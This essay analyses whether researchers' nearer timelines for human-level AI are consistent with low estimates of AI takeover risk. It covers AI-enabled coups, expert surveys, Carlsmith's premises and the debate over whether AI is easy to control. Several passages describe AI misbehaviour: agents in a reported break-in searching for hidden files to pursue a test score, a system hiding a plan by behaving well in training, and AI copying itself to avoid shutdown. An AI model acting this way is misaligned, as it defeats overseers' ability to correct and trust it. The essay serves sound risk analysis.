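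### People who use AI to seize power

Fear of monopoly resembles fear of takeover when the worry is that a small group of people could use AI to take control of a country. The AI would be obeying someone, so this differs from a takeover in which AI systems rule against humanity's will, but most of humanity might lose just as much say over its future.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then use, for instance in the military. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

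The first of these would remove an old protection, rulers' need for other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hard-liners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union and failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If a plot needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI system loyal to the plotters commands the weapons instead, the plot no longer depends on those commanders. In his June essay, Amodei makes the same point about a fully automated drone army and proposes making such weapons accountable to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders. He also warns about companies, noting that the East India Company took on many of the powers of a state.

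Several of the skeptics' reasons for calm do not apply to a coup by people using AI. Zador and LeCun argue that AI has no natural drive to dominate, but some people have one. LeCun promises systems that cannot escape their guardrails, but whoever writes the guardrails for an army of such systems decides whom it obeys. A coup does not require misalignment, which is the third of the five steps in the takeover argument. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, although one would help the group that controlled it.

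LeCun and Kelly have part of an answer in the wide distribution of AI. If many organizations have systems of similar quality, no single group has exclusive access to the best, and outsiders can more easily check a system for hidden loyalties if they can examine its weights. Amodei replies, in Kahn's account, that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power because running them still takes computing power. A citizen running one copy of a model could not compete with a government running ten million.

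An agency that can stop any company from training a model could also abuse that power by letting the president's allies continue and blocking everyone else. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if courts and officials are willing to enforce it against the government. LeCun's fear of excessive control over research is most persuasive here, where it doesn't depend on whether the heads of AI companies are honest.

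A shorter timeline brings this danger closer. A would-be dictator today needs many thousands of people to fight, spy and administer for him, and human-level AI could do much of that work. If it arrives around 2030, as Chollet expects, legislatures have only a few years to decide who may command automated weapons and how to check them for hidden loyalties. LeCun said in 2025 that human-level AI might come within a decade, and even that is less time than many countries take to agree on and carry out a military reform.

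A seizure of power by people could also lead to one by AI. A group that wanted to rule through machines would have to remove the officials, courts and independent engineers who could interfere with the machines. If the machines had aims of their own, few people would be left who could notice or stop them.

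## Whether nearer dates raised fear among other researchers

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also came to expect human-level AI much sooner. Both changed their minds within months of ChatGPT's release and became alarmed. But each also changed his mind about something besides the date, so it is hard to tell how much of their alarm came from the date.

### Hinton's two changes of mind

When he left Google in May 2023, Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In the part of the interview copied in a forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, he compared AI with what it had been five years earlier and said, "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary." He also thought Google and Microsoft were in a race that might be impossible to stop.

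His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years*. In April 2025 he told CBS 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less. In calendar years the two ranges are almost the same, 2028 to 2043 and 2029 to 2044, although PPC Land describes the later estimate as a significant acceleration since 2023. By 2025 he was also saying that AI agents were more dangerous than AI that only answers questions because they can act in the world, a worry that did not depend on the date.

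Hinton also changed his mind about digital computers. He came to accept the argument, which Jordan rejects, that AI will become superhuman because its copies can share what they learn. People exchange about 39 bits per second by talking. At that rate, reading out a trillion-parameter model would take about 13,000 years, while a fast data-center link can copy one in under a minute. If Hinton is right, superintelligence will follow soon after human-level AI.

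Hinton said of AI in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, "I don't think there's any chance of us maintaining control if they want control." Yet he told CBS that the chance of AI taking over was 10% to 20%, which he called a wild guess. If people would certainly lose, most of the remaining 80% to 90% must be cases in which AI never wants control. Hinton and LeCun therefore disagree most about how likely AI is to want it. Hinton thinks any capable agent that sets its own subgoals may come to want control, while LeCun thinks it will want only what its designers build in.

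### Bengio after ChatGPT

Bengio gave a fuller account of how his own view changed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. He recalls that he used to think human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI and understood the argument. But he thought it would matter only in the distant future, and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for systems that would probably be quite different from current ones.

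When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 was better at deliberate reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little besides using more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. He had also spent over two years working on his own method, which might give LLMs the reasoning ability they still lacked. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

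Like Chollet and LeCun, Bengio based a nearer date partly on hopes for his own research. Unlike them, he had stayed calm mainly because human-level AI seemed far off, and the new date removed that reason. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". LeCun also says that nobody has built a controllable human-level system, but he expects guardrail objectives to make one possible, while Bengio was unwilling to rely on a solution that nobody had found.

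Bengio's alarm doesn't require a high probability either. One of the main points of *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) is that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves to be taken seriously when so much is at stake. Two researchers can also agree on a probability and still differ a great deal in how worried they sound, as a story in his August essay illustrates. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance and thought the conservative response was to play it down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative response was to assume it would happen and take precautions.

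He also suspects that emotion affects researchers' opinions, since it is painful for them to think their life's work may be harmful. He told TIME it was like learning you had been building a bomb. This might explain why some researchers resist the argument, but he adds that people on both sides, including himself, are prone to bias.

### Individual estimates in 2026

More researchers have sounded alarmed this year as predicted dates have moved closer. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts were saying superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

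Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

These people work on AI safety, and most of them were worried long before 2026. Journalists also have more reason to report a frightening estimate than a dull one. Surveys are a better guide to what researchers across the field think.

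### What experts expected in 2026

In the newest survey, from November, more than half of the AI researchers who responded wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In a large survey three years earlier, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so they are only weak evidence that worry has grown.

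The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

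The panel's dates are much later than Chollet's, and they may be too late. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophes in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares the answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

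| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

When the same experts imagine very capable AI arriving by 2030, their estimates rise about fivefold, from 2% to 10%. Part of the rise is simply because such AI might not arrive this century in the slow scenario. But suppose it had an even chance of arriving by 2100 in that scenario, and all the danger came from the cases where it did. The risk given its arrival would then be 2% ÷ 0.5, or 4%, which is still well below 10%. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. But optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous in itself, because governments and society have less time to adapt.

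This question only approximates one about takeover, because it includes an engineered pandemic that people started with AI's help and excludes a takeover that killed nobody. The Institute also collected the answers before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Dates moved in 2023 but risk estimates did not

The best evidence on how AI researchers as a whole responded to ChatGPT comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and compares it with a similar survey from the year before. It defines human-level AI strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

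| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes this, median | 10% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome if human-level AI is built, mean | 14% | 9% |

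The forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The median estimates of extinction did not change. The last row comes closest to conditional risk, because Grace and colleagues told people to assume that human-level AI would be built at some point. The mean in that row fell. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome also fell, from 48% to 38%.

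This doesn't show that individual researchers felt the same about the risk after changing their dates. The two surveys reached different people, and the extinction questions in 2022 got only 149 and 162 answers. Some researchers could have become much more worried while others became less worried. But if nearer dates usually made researchers much more afraid, the averages should have risen.

The panel's fivefold increase does not contradict this. A move from 2060 to 2047 leaves decades to prepare, while the Institute's rapid scenario leaves a few years. Public letters about AI risk and the first serious plans for regulation also appeared in the year after ChatGPT's release, which may have reassured some people even as they moved their dates closer.

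### Skeptics and worried forecasters in the same study

Evidence of that kind of reassurance comes from a small study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 and published the next year. It brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

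At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention after GPT-4 came out.

The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its figure gives the risk if such AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. Disagreement about whether such AI will exist by 2100 therefore explains almost none of the gap between their risk estimates.

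The two groups disagreed far more about what would happen afterward. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected AI to take much longer to get far beyond human ability. They also thought that dangerous goals would be less common, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better.

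The groups were much closer over a thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being. This question covers more kinds of harm as well as more time, so it is hard to tell how much each narrowed the gap. Still, many of the skeptics seem to have doubted the risk partly because they thought AI's dominance over people, rather than human-level AI, was far off.

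The Institute measured how much each proposed question would change people's minds. In one of its examples, a skeptic whose initial estimate is 1% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, his estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 1%.

One of the most useful questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find dangerous abilities in an AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Answering it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Otherwise, the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations that AI seeks power, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment. Neither group thought AI's near-term economic effects or its progress in many ordinary abilities would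 change their minds much. A skeptic like this could see AI improve far faster than he expected and hardly raise his estimate of the risk. The Hugging Face break-in is closer to the evidence he asked for, though it falls short of an AI that copies itself to avoid shutdown.

### Whether skeptics know the arguments

Another explanation is that unworried researchers haven't looked into the subject. In Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis about intermediate goals, and those who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The answers clustered around two views of AI, as a tool people can control and as an agent they can't.

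Unfamiliarity with the subject may well explain why many ordinary researchers are calm, but not why the best-informed skeptics are. In the Institute's study, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the subject, and the skeptics could summarize the other side's arguments well, but their estimate of the risk barely changed. LeCun has argued publicly about instrumental convergence for years.

Doubt about LLMs is also common, and it does not always go with a low estimate of the risk. For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun's off-ramp claim therefore has considerable support, but his near-zero estimate of the risk looks less typical, given the 5% median that Grace and colleagues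 found. The AAAI did not ask for a probability of extinction, so its survey can't show whether people who doubt scaling are less afraid.

### Who answers, and how the question is worded

Survey answers about extinction depend heavily on wording. In the table from Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% from AI in general and 10% from people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

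Wording can have a much larger effect on people who are not experts. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected, but wording could easily explain why the result is 2% in one survey and 5% in another.

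The estimated dates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the researchers estimated the chance of human-level AI by certain years, and the other half named the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The first group's answers implied an even chance in 34 years, and the second group's implied 17. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116. The shift between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable than any single date because it appeared with both kinds of question.

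The researchers' dates for particular achievements have sometimes been far too late. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture three years later. Their estimates of extinction risk may be no more accurate, and nobody can check those in the same way.

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Grace's team kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly people with strong views about risk, and they found no sign of a large bias. But the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk.

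In summer 2024, University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers, and 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI while 9% saw more risks than benefits, according to Tech Brew (2025). When the survey asked an open question about the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named an existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) misstates this result in its title, because someone can worry about extinction and still worry more about misinformation.

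Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a talk about AI existential risk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the figure from Grace and colleagues for a similar question.

Selection can also make nearer dates and fear seem more closely connected than they are. Epoch AI describes a group of people who forecast AI progress for 2025, many of them junior AI professionals. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Both opinions are common in the AI safety community, and people who hold both are more likely to join it and to answer its surveys. Officials may be a more independent group. In the Institute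 for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, but only a sizable minority feared that humans were losing control of AI.

A better test would ask the same people about both dates and risk several times. The Forecasting Research Institute has done something close to this, asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025 and 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale in nine months. The institute does not seem to have published a similar comparison for catastrophic risk, so nobody can yet say how often people who come to expect human-level AI sooner also become more afraid.

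## Whether nearer dates and low risk are consistent

A person can expect human-level AI soon and consistently call a takeover very unlikely, but only if his conditional risk is close to zero. Counting every takeover by human-level AI built before a given year, whenever the takeover happens,

risk = chance of human-level AI by that year × conditional risk.

Suppose someone raises his chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 20% to 70%.

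| Conditional risk | Risk before the change | Risk after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 14% |

The risk becomes three and a half times as large in every row. A person in the first row could still call it practically zero, but a person in the last row should become noticeably more worried.

A nearer date for human-level AI matters less to someone who is sure it will come eventually. It raises their estimate of takeover risk by 2035, but their estimate over all time is the chance of takeover if human-level AI is built. LeCun has no doubt that machines will reach human level some day, and Marcus expects it by 2100. A nearer date should therefore mostly change when they expect any danger, unless it also changes how likely they think takeover is if such AI is built.

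### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate shows that the total risk may depend little on the timeline. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
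| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. Only the first premise is about timelines, so someone who was certain that such systems were coming but otherwise agreed with him would raise the estimate only to about 8%, the product of the other premises. Doubling the third premise to 80% would instead raise it to 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly lists timelines as a precondition and treats misalignment and power-seeking as further claims.

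A skeptic could bring the 8% down to 0.1% by sharply lowering the probability of one premise, such as the third from 40% to 0.5%. He could also get there by giving each of premises 2 to 5 about a third of the probability Carlsmith does, which makes them 27%, 13%, 22% and 13%. None of those numbers is extreme, so a near-zero estimate doesn't require certainty about any premise.

But such moderate numbers are harder to defend than they look. A skeptic who gives the fifth premise 13% must think that people would probably regain control even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power.

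Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact result. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also notes that catastrophe could happen in ways that don't fit all six premises. His later estimate of more than 10% would make the skeptic's task harder.

### When safety work needs time

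Some of Carlsmith's other premises depend on the date too. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, but adds that "50 years is a long time to make progress in this respect". He also expects smaller failures to come before very damaging ones, and people need time to learn from the smaller ones. Someone who moves the date for human-level AI from 2070 to 2030 can't simply reuse his other estimates.

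Suppose, for example, that safety researchers need between 0 and 20 years to finish their work, with every length equally likely. The conditional risk is 1% if they finish before human-level AI arrives and 10% if they don't.

| Years until human-level AI | Chance that the work is finished | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 7.75% |
| 10 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 20 or more | 100% | 1% |

Suppose someone is sure that human-level AI will arrive in either ten years or thirty, and puts the risk of takeover at 5.5% in the first case and 1% in the second. If he gives the earlier date a 20% chance, his total risk is 0.2 × 5.5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.9%. If he later raises that chance to 70%, the total is 0.7 × 5.5% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 4.2%. His estimate has more than doubled, although he hasn't changed his mind about what goals AI will have or how hard it is to make safe.

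LeCun could object that useful safety work can't begin yet, since he thinks nobody can make a machine safe before somebody has a design for it. The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general version of this argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* He sees little point in planning how to control AIs long before anyone can see in detail how they do the tasks where losing control would matter. If he is right, the years that count for safety work begin only when researchers can study the right kind of system.

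If LLMs can reach human level, those years have already begun, and Hanson's reason for waiting mostly no longer applies. They will begin later if human-level AI requires a successor to LLMs, and there may be few of them. Alexander points out in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that it took five years to get from the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to ChatGPT, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers, so they could quickly train a very large version of a new design.

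In the example above, suppose human-level AI arrives in ten years either way. If it is an LLM, researchers will have had ten more years with the right kind of system, and the conditional risk is 5.5%. If it uses a design invented three years before it arrives, and only those three years count, the risk is about 8.7%. So someone who expects human-level AI soon but thinks LLMs are a dead end is predicting the case with the least time for safety work.

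A nearer date could also reduce the risk. If AI reached human level in 2030, there would probably be few capable robots, and armies would still consist mostly of people. By 2060, automated factories and weapons might be everywhere. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes how AI could take over even without many robots, by first working its way into power and then having people spend decades building chips and robots until it no longer needs them. That would delay extinction but not the takeover. He also thinks an AI could manage without people after very little preparation, which is much harder to believe while people still do nearly all the physical work.

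### Which reasons depend on the date

The table shows which premises each skeptic relies on. A dash means the premise plays little part in his reasons for thinking takeover unlikely, though he might agree with it.

| | No explosion | Safe design | LLM evidence irrelevant | Intelligence is not power | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Main reason | — | — | Yes | — |
| LeCun | Yes | Main reason | Yes | — | — |
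| Kelly | Yes | — | — | Main reason | In part |
| Marcus | — | In part | — | In part | — |
| Jordan | Main reason | — | — | — | — |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Yes, but less firmly since 2026 | — | — | Yes | Main reason |
| **Independent of the date?** | Yes | Partly, since testing takes years | Yes | Mostly, while people run the machines | No, it only postpones the danger |

Marcus's main reason, that people are too varied and scattered for anything to kill them all, doesn't depend on the date, and it has no column because it is about extinction, not takeover. His remark that machines aren't trying to take over yet does depend on the date. It is the clearest argument anyone in this group still makes that the risk is low because the danger is far off.

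The claim that there will be no intelligence explosion comes in two versions, and only one is independent of the date. Chollet thinks an explosion is implausible at any time. Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 guest post for Noah Smith's newsletter, argues only that one is not imminent, which is reassuring only while that remains true. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith himself writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centers on an explosion, and that he has grown skeptical that this is the right discussion. He has a point if a large population of human-level systems could take over.

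The argument from slow adoption also relies on distance in time, but it measures from the invention of human-level AI rather than from today. A nearer date for that invention doesn't undermine the argument, but the argument implies only that the effects will arrive gradually. Kapoor and Narayanan more or less accept this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They say they don't look further ahead because they reject a fast takeoff. Their second premise therefore supports their first, so if the second is wrong, the first is much weaker too.

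Byrnes objects more directly to the prediction that adoption will be slow. He thinks real human-level AI won't need research and development to fit it into each new job. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do that work, and many LLM researchers expect AI to do it instead. But humans take up new occupations without having their brains redesigned, and a person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours. An AI that learned this way could move into new work as fast as its owners allowed.

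This objection is strong against delays that come from the technology but weaker against delays that come from institutions. A new surgeon also learns without anyone redesigning his brain, and hospitals still make him train for years before he operates alone. Hospitals would decide whether to require the same of an AI, so slow adoption depends partly on people choosing it. A short timeline doesn't change that choice by itself, but it usually comes with a race, and people in a race often choose to move faster.

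### Doubting LLMs and trusting their successor

LeCun is confident that LLMs won't reach human level and that the design that does will be safe. These claims don't contradict each other. Engineers can be confident about an unbuilt bridge because they can calculate the loads and know from existing bridges how steel behaves.

The world model and critic in LeCun's design have to learn from experience, and nobody knows what they would learn at human level. The closest thing to a record of how large trained networks behave comes from LLMs, which he considers the wrong kind of system. He can reject that evidence, but then he has only the design itself to support his view that takeover risk is low.

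His estimate also depends on LLMs not reaching human level, because he thinks they are unsafe by nature. Suppose he is 95% sure that they won't, and that the risk would be 10% if they did. LLMs would then add 0.5 percentage points to his conditional risk, even if his own design were perfectly safe. That is low but well above zero, and he can't reduce it by improving his design.

The same evidence can change both a skeptic's date for human-level AI and his reason for thinking takeover risk is low. For example, the reasoning models that moved Chollet's date also make it less likely that LLMs are a dead end. That barely weakens his argument against an intelligence explosion, but someone who thought the risk was low because LLMs were a dead end would have to move his date closer and raise his conditional risk because of the same test result. LeCun mostly avoids this problem because his hopes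 for a nearer date came largely from his own line of research.

### Belrose and Pope on why AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, consider the risk low without dismissing LLMs. Their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk". Byrnes quotes and answers them in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. As he understands them, they expect the most powerful future systems to learn in much the same way as today's LLMs. They use the properties of LLMs as evidence about those systems, so progress in LLMs doesn't threaten their argument the way it threatens LeCun's.

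Belrose and Pope compare developers' control over an AI with parents' control over a child. Parents can only set an example, reward and punish, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers can read and change any of a network's billions of weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. In training, a method called gradient descent works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would improve the network's score, then adjusts them all. Belrose and Pope argue that a network with a secret plan to kill people would be wasting circuits on it, and that gradient descent would repurpose those circuits to improve the score.

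Developers can also experiment in ways that psychologists can't. They can put the same AI into thousands of simulated situations, erase its memory after each one, and see exactly what difference a change makes. Belrose and Pope add that each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next, so people could stay in control even as AI becomes much more capable than they are.

In Carlsmith's terms, they mainly dispute the third premise. Lowering its probability from 40% to 5% and keeping his other numbers gives a conditional risk of about 1%, which is their figure. Carlsmith's total includes catastrophes in which people survive, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Their position is less demanding than LeCun's, because it allows a 5% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones.

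Being able to read an AI's weights helps only if researchers can make sense of them in time. Byrnes points out that researchers might need decades to find a satisfying explanation of why an LLM answered "apple" and not "banana", whereas airplane designers can usually explain a plane's odd behavior quickly. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares agrees that having the weights is a reason for hope, and that researchers can probably work out eventually how AIs work inside. But he thinks the slow pace of that research undermines the hope, and he sees "a problem of ordering". If human-level AI comes in 2030, an explanation that arrives in 2045 will be too late. Belrose and Pope's argument from access to the weights therefore gets weaker the sooner human-level AI is expected.

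Gradient descent also improves whatever the developers measure, which may not be what they want. OpenAI had full access to the weights of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but training still reinforced the model's attempts to find hidden files. A secret plan could survive training for a similar reason. If a system behaved well in training because it wanted to be released, the plan would improve its score, so gradient descent would not tend to remove it. Experiments would also be less useful, since a system that knew when it was being tested could behave differently elsewhere. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* lists that kind of awareness as another precondition of the danger.

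Belrose and Pope can fairly answer that the July agents were pursuing a test score, and that nobody has shown the agents had a hidden plan against people. Once OpenAI knew what its training had rewarded, it could change the reward. This kind of correction is what Belrose and Pope mean by control, and it works as long as developers notice the problem in time.

Each generation of AI can be relied on to control the next only if failures are very rare. If each of ten handovers has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. To keep the total risk near 1%, each handover would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time. One failure might not be fatal if people could detect it and go back to the previous generation, but a fast race would leave them less time to do so.

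Byrnes's main objection is that the essay doesn't apply to systems unlike LLMs. He expects a more brain-like AI that keeps learning as it thinks, as a person can learn something new by lying in bed thinking about string theory. Controlling what such a system sees would give people little control over what it concludes. Even reading the morning newspaper would change its weights, so earlier experiments on it would be out of date. He asked Belrose and Pope to say they would disavow the essay if the most powerful AI turned out to learn differently from LLMs.

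Belrose rejected the objection, arguing that the argument covers any AI whose developers adjust its circuits directly, and that they can test continued learning by letting copies learn in different settings and observing the results. This answers part of the objection, since developers can test a system that learns. But they would have to test it for as long as they meant to use it, or accept that it might change in ways they hadn't seen.

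Byrnes also thinks an easy method of control might not save anyone, because some people wouldn't use it. Someone who badly wants better solar cells, or victory in a war, might build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others might think it wrong to build minds that only obey, or might release a dangerous system just to see what happens. He doesn't believe anyone can think this through carefully and still put the chance of an eventual takeover as low as 1%. Belrose replies that decent people have kept dangerous ones more or less under control for thousands of years, and expects well-behaved AIs to do the same with rogue ones. That history gives reason for hope about human survival, but it also includes conquests and slavery, in which the people who lost control didn't get it back for generations.

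LeCun thinks LLMs are unsafe because of how they work, while Belrose and Pope think systems trained like LLMs are easy to control, so their low risk estimates don't support each other. A reader could consistently combine the optimistic parts of both views, trusting training if LLMs reach human level and guardrails if LeCun's design does, and conclude that risk is low either way. But LeCun can't adopt that position without giving up his main complaint about LLMs.

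### How much confidence "zero" requires

A nearer date raises the confidence a skeptic needs in his premise. Suppose takeover is impossible if his premise is true, and he has no better estimate than Carlsmith's 8% if it is false. To keep his estimate of takeover risk from AI built by 2035 below 0.1%, he needs to be about 94% sure of the premise if human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by then, and about 98% sure if it has a 70% chance. If he moves his date closer but keeps the same risk estimate, he has in effect become more confident in his premise and should have a reason for that.

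Several moderately good arguments can together justify as much confidence as one excellent argument. If a skeptic has two independent arguments and is 90% sure of each, the chance that both fail is 1%, and 1% of 8% is 0.08%. LeCun is in the best position to use this defense, since he argues that progress will be gradual, that engineers will fix problems by trial and error, and that his guardrails will work. But these arguments are likely to fail together. If progress turned out to be sudden, engineers would have little time for trial and error, and any faults in the guardrails would remain. In the two-argument example, if the second argument failed half the time when the first did, the result would be 0.4%.

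LeCun comes closest to claiming that takeover risk is zero, which is a stronger claim than an untested design can support. His arguments could justify a low estimate, perhaps 1% or less for someone who finds most of them convincing, but they don't justify having no concern at all. His company gains if LLMs fail, just as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gain if people think LLMs are powerful, but these interests don't determine whether anyone's premises are true.

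Chollet's two positions are consistent, but they leave open whether a large number of human-level systems would be safe. His nearer date for human-level AI makes that question more urgent, and he has written much less about it than about intelligence explosions.

Kelly never clearly changed a predicted date for human-level AI, and Marcus has hardly changed his, so the question of consistency barely applies to them. Neither claims the risk of takeover is zero.

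Jordan, Kapoor and Narayanan give no figure for the risk of takeover, so nobody can show that their numbers are inconsistent. But a shorter timeline would undermine Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because it would give them less warning of AI research that runs without people.
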